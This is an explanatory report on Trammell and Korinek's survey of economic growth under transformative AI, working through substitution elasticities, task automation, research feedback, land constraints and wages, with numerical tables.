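# Trammell and Korinek's framework for economic growth under transformative AI

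## What the survey is and the concepts it uses

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, surveys models of a future in which machines can do most or all of the work that people do now. Economists had written many such models, each with its own notation and its own idea of what AI changes. Trammell and Korinek simplified them and put them into one notation, so readers can trace a result, such as falling wages, back to the assumption behind it. They ask under what conditions AI would end the steady growth of the industrial era, and what would then happen to wages and the split of income between workers and the owners of capital (machines, buildings, computers and other equipment).

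### Authors, versions and scope

In the survey's early days, Trammell was a graduate student at Oxford and discussed it on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, 2021). He has since moved to Stanford. Korinek is at the University of Virginia and is also first author of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), written with Charles Jones and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. That paper covers output, wages and unemployment from 2026 to 2030. The survey has a longer horizon and includes little about the transition.

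The first version of the survey came out in October 2020 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Trammell and Korinek (2020) wrote it for anyone comfortable with a moderate amount of mathematical notation, including non-economists. They kept revising it, and a version dated February 2023, which still has the October 2020 cover, ends with a table of 25 scenarios. The same table appears in Trammell and Korinek (2023), which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, issued that October as Working Paper 31815. For each scenario, they cite the work that introduced the underlying model. That work does not always discuss the scenario itself, so a row that cites the economist William Nordhaus is not a forecast by him.

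In September 2025 Trammell and Korinek rewrote the paper and kept its number, so a citation of "NBER 31815" can refer to either of two quite different texts. The revision is less than half as long, has 12 scenarios, and separates the conclusions they hold firmly from those they do not. In the 2023 abstract, they wrote that automating research speeds growth further. In the revision, they call the effects of automating production robust, but write that automating research may not transform the economy on its own.

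Trammell and Korinek published the survey in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026 (volume 18, pages 589–611). The abstract that the NBER now prints beside that reference differs from the revision's only in describing wages as "the product of" exploding output and a plummeting labour share, where the revision used "multiplying" to mean the same thing.

All the versions share some simplifications. Trammell and Korinek focus on average wages, treat all workers as alike in most of the models, and assume that everyone has a job. They concede that many people would stop working if wages fell far enough, so a scenario with collapsing wages may be better read as one with mass unemployment.

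### The Kaldor facts

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out two regularities in American and British records from the mid-19th to the mid-20th century. Averaged over long periods, output per person grew at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share, the fraction of output that goes to wages, stayed roughly constant at about two thirds. Other industrial countries fit the same pattern, and it has held in the decades since. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

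Economists came to expect growth models to reproduce these Kaldor facts, and most models of long-run growth are built to do so. Trammell and Korinek think this habit, more than any theoretical result, explains why economists have paid so little attention to faster growth. They point out that the world economy's growth rate has risen over several centuries, from near zero before the Industrial Revolution, and that constant growth looks like a feature of certain countries in a certain period. (The labour share is hard to estimate for earlier centuries and has no clear trend.) This history removes a reason for ruling out acceleration, but Trammell and Korinek still need a mechanism to explain why AI in particular would cause it.

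### The production function

The mechanism starts from a production function, a formula that converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. With output Y, capital K and labour L, the basic version is

Y = [(AK)^rho + (BL)^rho]^(1/rho)

A stands for capital-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as adding machines, and B stands for labour-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as adding workers. If capital and labour both double, output doubles.

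Rho, the substitution parameter, expresses how well one input can replace the other and is calculated from the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. If they raise it by 2%, the elasticity is 2. Subtracting one from the elasticity and dividing the result by the elasticity gives rho, which is −1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

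When the elasticity of substitution is below one (rho negative), the inputs are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Left and right shoes are the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero. When it is above one (rho positive), the inputs are gross substitutes, and either can sustain growth without the other. At rho = 1 they are perfect substitutes. At rho = 0 the formula becomes Y = (AK)^a × (BL)^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

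The elasticity also determines how income is divided between capital and labour. Trammell and Korinek use consumer goods as an analogy. Other goods are poor substitutes for food, so when food became plentiful, its price fell steeply and people spent a smaller share of their income on it. People spent a larger share on factory goods as these became plentiful, because they easily replace handmade ones. The income shares of capital and labour follow the same pattern. In a competitive market, a worker earns the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of labour, and the labour share is (BL/Y)^rho. In the Cobb-Douglas case, it is 1−a regardless of the quantities of capital and labour.

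A small calculation makes the differences visible. Set A, B and L to 1, and let capital rise from 1 to 9.

| Rho | Output | Labour share | Wage | Extra output from one more unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (gross complements) | 0.5 → 0.9 | 50% → 90% | 0.25 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.01 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.5) | 1 → 3 | 50% → 50% | 0.5 → 1.5 | 0.5 → 0.17 |
| 0.5 (gross substitutes) | 4 → 16 | 50% → 25% | 2 → 4 | 2 → 1.33 |
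| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 2 → 10 | 50% → 10% | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Only the changes along a row mean anything; the starting levels differ because of the way the formula is built.

With rho at −1 the formula reduces to K/(K+1). Output rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and can never pass 1, however many machines there are, because one unit of labour has to serve them all. Labour is the bottleneck, and its share of income rises to 90%. By the end of the table, an extra machine adds a twenty-fifth of what it added at the start (last column), so investment cannot keep such an economy growing.

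With rho at 0.5 the formula becomes (√K + 1)², and output goes from 4 to 16. An extra machine always adds more than 1 to output, so accumulation can go on indefinitely. The labour share halves, from 50% to 25%, but the wage doubles, from 2 to 4, because output quadruples. Many arguments about AI and pay go wrong by treating a falling labour share and a rising wage as incompatible.

Trammell and Korinek place rho at zero or below in the actual economy, relying on a 2022 review of the estimates by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that capital and labour are already gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek answer that this conflicts with the direct estimates, and that gross substitution should by now have produced accelerating growth and a falling labour share. This is a good answer for existing machines, but it does not settle what rho will be once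 AI can do other kinds of work. A constant rho is also a simplification, since the 2023 text allows that the true value may change over time and with the relative abundance of machines and workers.

### Why growth today depends on labour-augmenting technology

If capital and labour are gross complements, adding machines and improving them both raise output only up to the same limit. The first row of the table ends with nine units of capital and output of 0.9. Doubling A, so that every machine does the work of two, raises output only to 0.95, while doubling B raises it to 1.64. If capital then doubles as well, output reaches 1.8, twice the original. The wage also doubles, from 0.81 to 1.62, and the labour share is still 90%.

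Repeating that step every year produces an economy that satisfies both Kaldor facts. Capital keeps pace because people save part of a growing output. For this to happen, Trammell and Korinek note, the saving rate multiplied by A must be at least as large as the growth rate of B plus that of the population. Otherwise, too little capital accumulates and it becomes the bottleneck. In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa showed that, in this framework, long-run growth in output per person and wages requires labour-augmenting progress. Rich countries have achieved such progress at about 2% a year. According to work by Daron Acemoglu, firms have had a reason to aim for it because inventions that augment the scarcer input are usually more profitable.

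AI that only raised A would therefore change little. Larger effects require a change in the relation between capital and labour, so Trammell and Korinek's 2025 revision defines transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. The 2023 text defined it by its effects, as AI that breaks one or both of the Kaldor facts. A research tool that permanently sped up growth by making human scientists more productive would meet the 2023 definition, but not the 2025 one if growth still depended on those scientists. The 2025 definition also makes "transformative AI breaks the Kaldor facts" a claim someone could dispute, rather than one that is true by definition. The rest of this report uses the 2025 definition.

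### Shapes of growth

"Faster growth" can mean several things, and the scenarios differ mainly in which of them they produce.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate. An economy growing at 2% a year keeps doubling about every 35 years. AI could raise growth to a higher constant rate, such as 10% a year, and it would still be exponential.

In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the rate doubles each period, and technology doubles once in the first period, then technology doubles twice in the second and four times in the third. The 2023 text classifies this as a "Type I growth explosion", a term from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones for any growth rate that rises without limit but stays finite at every date.

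Hyperbolic growth, or a "Type II growth explosion", would reach infinity at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek explain it with a technology whose growth rate is proportional to its level. If the technology doubles in the first period, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes only half a period, the one after that a quarter, and then an eighth. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on converges to 2, so the level approaches infinity as the second period ends.

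Starting each path at 1, with one doubling in the first period, gives these levels:

| Period | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | diverges |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | – |

Trammell and Korinek note that infinite output is physically impossible, as is eternal exponential growth. A hyperbolic result means that the economy would follow a hyperbolic path for a while, until something the model omits, perhaps land or energy, limited growth. We can't tell from the shape of the curve how long that would take.

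The 2023 and 2025 summary tables use different symbols for growth. In the 2023 table's growth column, a single plus means a higher level of output with no change in the growth rate, and a double plus means a higher growth rate. In the 2025 table, a single plus means a higher growth rate, D means double-exponential growth, and H means hyperbolic growth.

### The order of questions

Using the framework on a particular scenario comes down to answering five questions in turn.

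1. Which sector does AI automate: the production of goods and services, research and development, or both? The authors' confidence depends heavily on this, as they are much surer of what follows from automating production.
2. How well does capital replace labour in that sector? The answer is a value of rho, and the decisive matter is whether it is above zero. For wages it also matters whether substitution is perfect or only good.
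3. How strong is the research feedback? Better technology yields more output and so more resources for research, but new ideas may become harder to find. Two parameters describe the balance: lambda, for how research output scales with research effort, and beta, for how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.
4. What stays fixed? Land and natural resources are the usual candidates. Population belongs here too wherever people remain necessary.
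5. What follows for growth, for the labour share and for wages? The wage comes last because it depends on the other two: it is output multiplied by the labour share, divided by the number of workers.

Changing a single answer can alter the outcome. In the 2025 table, automating production with good but imperfect substitution and no fixed input gives double-exponential growth in both output and wages. With a Cobb-Douglas natural-resource constraint and the other answers unchanged, growth instead settles at a higher constant rate and the effect on wages becomes ambiguous. The labour share goes to zero in both cases.

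All of these results are conditional, and Trammell and Korinek attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The number of rows with a given outcome doesn't measure its probability, since it depends on which models economists chose to write and how finely Trammell and Korinek divided them. They do make some qualitative judgements, such as that growth is likely to rise once the automation of production has gone far enough. For an overall estimate, the 2023 text refers readers to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about even odds that the economic growth rate would rise at least tenfold if developers build artificial general intelligence this century, meaning AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human.

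## How to work through the automation of production

Suppose AI automates the production of goods and services while research carries on as before, so that technology improves at a rate the model takes as given. The easiest case to work through is perfect substitution, in which machines can do everything that workers do. The production function is then a simple sum:

Y = AK + BL

### Machines that build machines

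Trammell and Korinek point out that A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output in new machines, the capital stock and output eventually grow at a rate of about sA, less wear and tear. With A at 0.5 and a saving rate of 20%, growth before wear and tear is 10% a year without any technological progress. The labour share, BL/(AK + BL), goes to zero because AK keeps compounding and BL does not.

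If A also rises by 2% a year, so does the growth rate sA. It reaches 20% after about 35 years and 40% after about 70, so output grows double-exponentially. Inventors have a reason to raise A. Labour no longer limits what capital can produce, so improving capital, the plentiful input, pays better than improving labour, the scarce one. Until now, firms have had the opposite incentive.

Growth can accelerate even if capital and labour are not perfect substitutes. In a model by William Nordhaus, which Trammell and Korinek simplify in their 2023 text, AI does not appear in the equations. Nordhaus assumes only that it raises the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. Output grows at the lower of two rates, sA and the growth rate of B, when capital and labour are gross complements, and at the higher rate when they are gross substitutes. If sA is 10% and labour-augmenting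 progress is 2%, the change in elasticity alone raises growth from 2% to 10%, and a rising A then raises it further. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the elasticity may have to exceed one by some margin, depending on the other parameters, before capital accumulation can sustain growth by itself.

Under standard preferences, households would not cut their saving enough to stop the acceleration. The interest rate in this economy equals A, so it rises as machines improve, and households might respond by saving either more or less. Either way, the growth rate they choose for their consumption is the interest rate minus their discount rate, divided by a number that measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. If the interest rate rises without limit, so does the growth of consumption. Saving could fall fast enough to prevent this only if their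 dislike of uneven consumption also rose without limit as they grew richer.

The known exceptions are models in which the people who save are not the people who gain from automation. In one by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, the young save half their wages and the old spend all they own. If robots become four times as productive, the wage ends up at half its old level, so the young invest half as much, and after a single good period output settles lower than before. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes a similar result by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which collapsing wages cut saving until the capital stock shrinks. But on current evidence, people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital income, so a shift of income towards capital should raise saving. That argument would be weaker in a country where retirees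 hold most of the capital and are running it down.

Machines also have to be good at making machines. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray showed that, given plenty of other capital, one unit of robot labour must be able to produce more than one unit of robot labour. Otherwise, robots raise the ceiling on output but not the long-run growth rate. Conversely, self-replicating machines can drive rapid growth even where people remain necessary for consumer goods. If capital and labour combine in Cobb-Douglas form in the consumer goods sector, consumption grows quickly while the labour share stays constant, so only one of the Kaldor facts fails. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly one.

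### When costly robots become worth buying

Nordhaus's model takes the rise in the elasticity as given. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson showed that machines can begin to replace workers without any change in the technology. In his model, machines that can replace people are possible from the start but too expensive to build. Firms invest in ordinary equipment instead, which complements workers and raises their wages. Eventually a worker costs more than a machine that could do the same job, and firms begin to build the machines.

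Trammell and Korinek give a compact version. Let a be the exponent on equipment in a Cobb-Douglas production function, and let a robot that does one worker's job cost R units of output. Robots start to pay when

K/L > R × a/(1 − a)

If a is one third and R is 100, the threshold is 50 units of capital per worker. Robots ten times as expensive raise it to 500. If capital per worker grows at 2% a year, the economy still reaches the higher threshold, but about 116 years later. Past the threshold, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin, and the economy behaves as in the previous subsection.

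Cheaper AI thus brings the date forward. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fast growth with a plummeting labour share will probably come at some point, regardless of current economic data. This conclusion depends on two premises, that machines able to do all work can be built at some finite cost and that wages keep rising until then.

### The task model

Automation in practice proceeds piece by piece. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, represent production as a range of tasks that are gross complements. Capital can do a fraction b of them, and only people can do the rest. Spreading each input evenly puts K/b units of capital on every automated task and L/(1 − b) units of labour on every other. The result is the production function of the baseline model again, with

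A = b^((1−rho)/rho) and B = (1−b)^((1−rho)/rho)

Since rho is negative, a larger b means a smaller A and a larger B. Automating a task therefore acts like technology that augments labour and depletes capital, because capital has to cover more tasks.

With rho at −1, B is 1/(1 − b)². It equals 4 when machines can do half the tasks and 16 when they can do three quarters. Halving the remaining tasks puts twice as many workers on each one and halves the number of tasks that limit output, so B quadruples. If capital is abundant, output per worker is approximately B, and automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year yields growth of about 2%.

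Aghion and colleagues simulated such a path, with 2% growth. The fraction of automated tasks approaches 100%, yet capital's share of income levels off at around one third, because automated goods become so cheap that people spend only a limited part of their income on them, however many there are. If this is right, the labour-augmenting progress of the past two centuries may have consisted of mechanisation, and AI that takes over tasks at the same pace would continue normal growth. This balance requires automation to be the only kind of progress. If the machines doing the automated tasks also keep improving, either growth or the capital share will generally rise over time.

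The pattern ends when machines can do every task, since capital and labour are then perfect substitutes. It can also end earlier. The production function above holds only while there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task:

K/b > L/(1 − b)

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) builds its analysis around this condition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do.) With ten units of capital per unit of labour, the condition fails once machines can do more than 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%. There is then too little capital to do all the tasks that machines could do, so people do some of them, and an extra worker is worth as much as an extra machine. The remaining tasks still require people, but people are no longer scarce. If automation permanently stays ahead of capital accumulation, the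 economy grows as if capital and labour were perfect substitutes, even though machines still can't do some tasks.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He calls the work that growth requires bottleneck work, and the rest accessory work. Once computers do all the bottleneck work, output becomes linear in computing power and labour, even if some accessory work is left entirely to humans.

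### New tasks

These models assume a fixed list of tasks, but real economies keep adding new ones, such as web development and data science, which did not exist a century ago. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled an economy that automates old tasks while creating new ones that people initially do better than machines. If both happen at the same speed, the automated fraction stays constant and growth is balanced. Profit incentives help keep the two speeds equal. When automation is faster, there is too little capital to use it, so another automation patent is worth little. When task creation is faster, automating the new tasks becomes more profitable.

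Trammell and Korinek warn that projecting how fast AI takes over the tasks in O*NET, a database of American occupations, may substantially underestimate the distance to transformative AI, because new tasks will have been added to the list by then. But they hold that people have a finite set of cognitive and physical capabilities, so machines that have all of them can do any new task a person could.

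Korinek and Suh illustrate the point with prompt engineering, which consists of deciding what output one wants from an AI system, writing a request, reading the answer, judging it and choosing whether to try again. All of these operations are older than the job. The reply holds for the end point, provided that machines acquire every capability at a competitive cost, but it leaves open how many decades of new work might come first. Korinek and Suh also analyse the case in which human tasks have no upper limit of complexity. If enough very hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. Their reason for considering a limit on complexity is that the brain has finite computing capacity.

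### Land and other fixed factors

Another objection is that machines need land, energy and minerals. Suppose that such a fixed factor enters production in Cobb-Douglas form, with a constant share of income, and that machines and people supply the rest. Growth no longer accelerates indefinitely. It settles at

growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − capital share)

(One sentence in the September 2025 text swaps the land and capital shares, but the equation is correct.) The division reflects repeated reinvestment. Technology that raises output by 1% also leads to 1% more capital, which raises output by a further 1% times the capital share, and so on. With technology growth of 1% a year and a capital share of 33%, as in an economy that still depends on workers, output grows by 1.5% a year. If machines replace workers and land's share of income is 5%, the capital share is 95% and growth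 is 20%. The result is sensitive to the land share. A land share of 10% would give growth of 10%, and a share of 20% would give 5%.

Hanson's calibration uses the same logic with more detail. His exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital, which leaves 0.23 for whatever people can't accumulate. Population grows at 1.5% a year, general technology at 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Before robots pay, growth is

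(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.52) = 4.3%

Afterwards computers take over labour's exponent, and growth is

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.77) = 45%

The world economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Nearly all of the faster rate comes from the fall in computer prices. If those prices halved only every ten years, the same formula would give growth of 3.2% before automation and 12.5% after, a much smaller increase, though still fourfold.

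A resource that is a gross complement to everything else has a harsher effect. Its share of income rises towards 100%, and growth stops unless technology makes the resource itself more productive. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is near. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, with no clear rise, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But if energy use rose in step with the economy, 20% annual growth would use up a 5,000-fold margin in about 47 years, compared with about 430 years at 2%.

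Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that people who invoke physical limits rarely say how much acceleration those limits would still permit. The Cobb-Douglas formula can be used to calculate this. If the resource is a gross complement, the calculation would also require knowing how much of it is left and how fast technology can reduce the amount needed.

### Wages

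The labour share goes to zero in nearly all of these cases, but wages do not necessarily fall with it. When capital and labour are the only inputs and are good but imperfect substitutes, the wage rises in proportion to output raised to the power 1 − rho. With rho at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in output multiplies the wage by ten.

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have different skills from the locals, both sides gain from trade and total pay to the locals rises, although those in the most exposed occupations may lose. If the newcomers have the same skills (perfect substitution), local wages return to their earlier level once investment has caught up with the larger workforce. The wage then equals B, and it grows only if labour-augmenting technology does.

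That comparison assumes that better robots don't reduce the equipment workers have. Suppose one sector uses only robots and another uses people together with equipment. As robots improve, investors move capital into the robot sector until returns in the two sectors are equal, which leaves each worker with less equipment. If the exponent on equipment in the human sector is one third, wages rise only if labour-augmenting progress there is more than half as fast as the improvement in robots. If robots improved by 10% a year, that progress would have to exceed 5% a year, well above the 2% that rich countries have managed.

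Limited land is the other reason wages could fall, because more and more machines and people have to share a fixed amount of it. If all progress is capital-augmenting and land has a Cobb-Douglas share, wages rise as long as rho is below the combined share of capital and labour. With a land share of 5%, that threshold is 0.95, so wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution exceeds 20. With an elasticity of 2, wages would grow nearly half as fast as output.

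An elasticity of 20 is far higher than any economists have measured, but measurements of existing machines are weak evidence about robots designed to do every human job. If machines substitute perfectly for workers and production also uses land, the wage falls at the same rate as machines improve. Wages in Hanson's model therefore eventually halve about every two years, along with computer prices, and could drop below what a person needs to live. People who own a constant fraction of the capital would still see their incomes soar. If land is a gross complement, the wage also goes to zero, and landowners receive almost all income.

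Some work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. Korinek has suggested childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. In Hanson's calibration, if such jobs keep a small exponent of 0.05 for human labour, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise in line with output instead of falling.

Korinek and Suh followed wages through the transition itself, using simulations with an elasticity between tasks of 0.5.

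| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
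| Business as usual with a 10% fixed factor | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Peak after about 10 years, then decline |

Wages rise at first because partial automation is labour-augmenting. They collapse when automation outpaces capital accumulation and labour is no longer scarce. In the fourth scenario, they recover because accumulation catches up. Korinek stresses in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may decline even if full automation never arrives. In the last scenario, automation is the only form of progress, so the fixed factor eventually halts growth.

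With the parameter values in these simulations, faster automation raises long-run wage growth up to a rate of 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation lowers wage growth, and above 18%, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there. The 18% threshold equals the economy's long-run growth rate after full automation. That rate follows from an assumed output of 0.5 per unit of capital, so both thresholds would change with that assumption.

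Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust and the later fall much less so. Today's data come from an economy in which capital and labour are complements. Many production functions fit those data equally well but imply different wages once the two become perfect substitutes. For example, with rho at −1, one can rewrite the function to make the wage after full automation nine times as high without changing anything observable now.

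## How to work through the automation of research, alone and with production

The models so far took the pace of technological progress as given. Trammell and Korinek find growth harder to predict when AI automates research but the production of goods and services still needs people. Long-run growth may rise only moderately, or it may explode faster than in any model where AI automates production alone.

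### The research equation

As long as capital and labour are gross complements in production, output is roughly proportional to AL, where A now stands for technology in general. Technology comes from research:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−beta) × L^lambda

If lambda is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, because some of them duplicate work or wait for each other's results. If beta is 1, ideas get harder to find so quickly that each time technology doubles, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve halves.

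Economists call this model semi-endogenous. Research drives growth, but growth lasts only while research effort keeps rising, so in the long run technology grows at lambda/beta times the rate of population growth. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that ratio at about one third for the economy as a whole. Each time technology doubles, research effort must therefore rise eightfold (two to the power of three) to keep the growth rate constant.

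### Automating research alone

If AI makes capital a gross substitute for labour in research, capital takes the place of L in the equation. Capital grows in line with output, which is proportional to AL, so

growth rate of A = constant × A^(lambda − beta) × L^lambda

Technology now contributes to its own growth. With a fixed population, growth sustains itself if lambda equals beta and is hyperbolic if lambda is larger. If lambda is smaller, growth fades unless the population keeps growing.

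The estimate by Bloom and colleagues fails this test. Doubling technology doubles the capital available for research, but when lambda/beta is one third, it takes eight times as much capital to keep technology growing at the same rate. Steady growth still rises from one third of population growth to one half, because the multiplier is now lambda/(beta − lambda). If the population grows at 1% a year, steady growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

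A note to the 2025 summary table defines weak, intermediate and strong feedback by whether lambda/(lambda − beta) is below, equal to or above 1. This does not match the text, because the expression is negative when lambda is below beta and undefined when they are equal. The correct comparison is between lambda and beta. The table lists double-exponential growth for the intermediate case, which is right if the population is growing.

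The temporary boom after automation could be large even when the test fails. Joseph Carlsmith has estimated that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. Suppose automation raised research effort a hundredfold. With a ratio of one third and a fixed population, technology would improve tenfold, more than a century's progress at 2% a year, before growth fell back to its old rate.

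A boom on that scale might also produce machines that automate production, in which case the slowdown would never come. Until production was automated, it would still require people, so the labour share would probably stay positive.

AI may well take over research one task at a time. Aghion and colleagues showed that if research tasks are gross complements, automating some of them and then stopping raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year raises the growth rate, for the same reason as in production. With rho at −1, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as 2% annual growth in the number of researchers. At a ratio of one third, that adds about 0.67 percentage points to the growth rate.

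### Why the ratio may be higher for AI

The estimate of one third comes from human research, and AI research might differ in both parameters. Lambda might be higher because added computing power can go into larger, better integrated systems, whereas added people are separate brains that communicate slowly. Beta might be lower. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues have modelled discovery as the combination of existing ideas, and a large AI system could consider bigger combinations than a human brain can. But this would reduce only the part of beta that comes from the limits of human minds. Aghion and colleagues point out that if ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are gone, AI will have the same difficulty.

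Selection also makes the measured returns to adding researchers understate what copies of the best researcher could do, because as research expanded, it drew in people who were less good at it. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that without this effect the ratio would be about three fifths, which is still below 1.

Estimates above 1 come from particular industries. The efficiency of semiconductors has doubled about every 18 months, while the semiconductor research workforce has grown a fifth as fast, which implies a ratio of about 5. The true figure is lower if the industry benefited from advances made elsewhere.

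Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case for software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

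The estimates they collect range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. They arrive at a range of 1 to 4 after allowing for new capabilities as well as greater efficiency. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and an explosion in software alone would happen without that growth.

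| Field | Lambda/beta | Research effort needed to maintain growth after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 1/3 | 8 times |
| Whole economy, without selection (Ekerdt and Wu) | 3/5 | 3.2 times |
| AI software, fixed computing power (Eth and Davidson) | 0.5 to 2 | 4 to 1.4 times |
| Semiconductors | 5 | 1.15 times |

Automated research supplies twice the effort, so software could fall on either side of the threshold. A University of Chicago team writing for the research group Epoch AI found that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, which favours the lower half of the range. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the data in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

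Even a very high ratio for chips or software might not carry over to the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues note that the speed of machine computation has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly since then and are subject to thermodynamic limits. When essential tasks are gross complements, the ones that are hard to improve determine growth.

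### What could hold automated research back

Research may need information that only real economic activity produces, through what economists call learning by doing. If such information is a gross complement to research effort, as data is to computing power in AI training, even a very large number of brilliant virtual researchers would eventually run short of it. The limiting input would then grow with the economy as a whole, and the high ratios for chips and software would matter less. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) makes the related argument that AI systems can become good at solving problems in general only by working on real problems in the outside world, which takes time and money.

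Limits to parallel work are a separate difficulty. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with production. A firm that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same thing produce the same paper, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Progress therefore depends on how well researchers can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell thinks methods for doing this have so far kept up well enough that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but they might not keep up if automation multiplied research effort very quickly.

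The survey includes an extreme case in which technology can grow only so fast, however many researchers there are, perhaps because some experiments must be done in sequence. Automating research brings the economy closer to this limit but doesn't raise it. Growth could still explode if better technology raises the limit, but nobody yet knows how the limit depends on the level of technology.

The economy-wide data can't rule this out, because Bloom and colleagues estimate lambda/beta and not the two parameters separately. The ratio determines whether growth explodes, but the date depends on the difference between them. When lambda exceeds beta, the model reaches infinity after

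1 / ((lambda − beta) × initial growth rate) years

Suppose the ratio of lambda to beta is 5 and initial growth is 20% a year. If lambda is 0.5 and beta is 0.1, growth in the model becomes infinite after 12.5 years. If they are 0.05 and 0.01, it takes 125 years.

Creative destruction could remove the incentive to do research. An innovator profits only until someone else comes up with something better. If innovations arrived ever faster, each would earn money for less time, until firms stopped investing in them. Trammell and Korinek observe that in many models of this kind, capital is already the only input to research, yet growth does not explode. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation has one step that machines can do and another that needs people. Speeding up the mach step shortens the time for which the human step is profitable, so partial automation can even reduce growth.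 Because this limit comes from the choices of private firms, public funding or prizes could weaken it.

### Automating production as well

If AI also automates production, technology has a second route back to research, because the repeated reinvestment that multiplied growth in the model with land also multiplies the capital available for research. Let a be the capital share in production, x the exponent on capital in the research equation, and both production functions Cobb-Douglas. With a fixed population, capital is then proportional to A^(1/(1 − a)), and growth is hyperbolic if

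x / (1 − a) > beta

Aghion and colleagues introduced this result to show that growth can explode before automation is complete. (Trammell later found an error in their proof and supplied a correct one.)

When AI fully automates research, x equals lambda. At a ratio of one third, the condition holds if 1 − a is less than one third, so the threshold is a capital share of two thirds. The current share of about 33% fails and 95% passes easily. The reason is again how much capital each doubling of technology provides, compared with the eightfold increase that research needs:

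| Capital share in production | Increase in capital when technology doubles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.8 times | Growth fades |
| 67% | 8 times | Growth is constant |
| 95% | About a million times | Growth is hyperbolic |

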